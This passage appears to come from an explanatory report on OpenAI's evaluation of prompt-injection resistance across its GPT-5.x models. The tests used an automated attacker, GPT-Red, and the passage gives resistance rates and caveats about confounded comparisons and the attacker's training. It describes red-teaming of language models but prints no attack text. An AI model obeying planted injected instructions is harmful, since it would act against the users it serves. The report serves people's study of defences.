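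Later releases resisted some known attacks much better. The share of attacks imitating a model's own reasoning that were resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. In the announcement, OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, that its ordinary abilities were unaffected, and that it did not refuse more legitimate requests.

These are OpenAI's results on its own models, and the releases differ in many ways besides their safety training. Newer models may be better at distinguishing a user's instructions from planted text even without practice on GPT-Red's attacks. The intermediate releases aren't a clean comparison either, because OpenAI had already trained some of them on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. The paper dates this practice to GPT-5.2, while the announcement dates it to GPT-5.3.

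The attacker in the fresh test, GPT-Red, may also have been somewhat out of date. It could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 during the test, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It had also trained less on multi-turn attacks, attacks using images, and jailbreaks than on text-based prompt injections. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might succeed more than 4% of the time.
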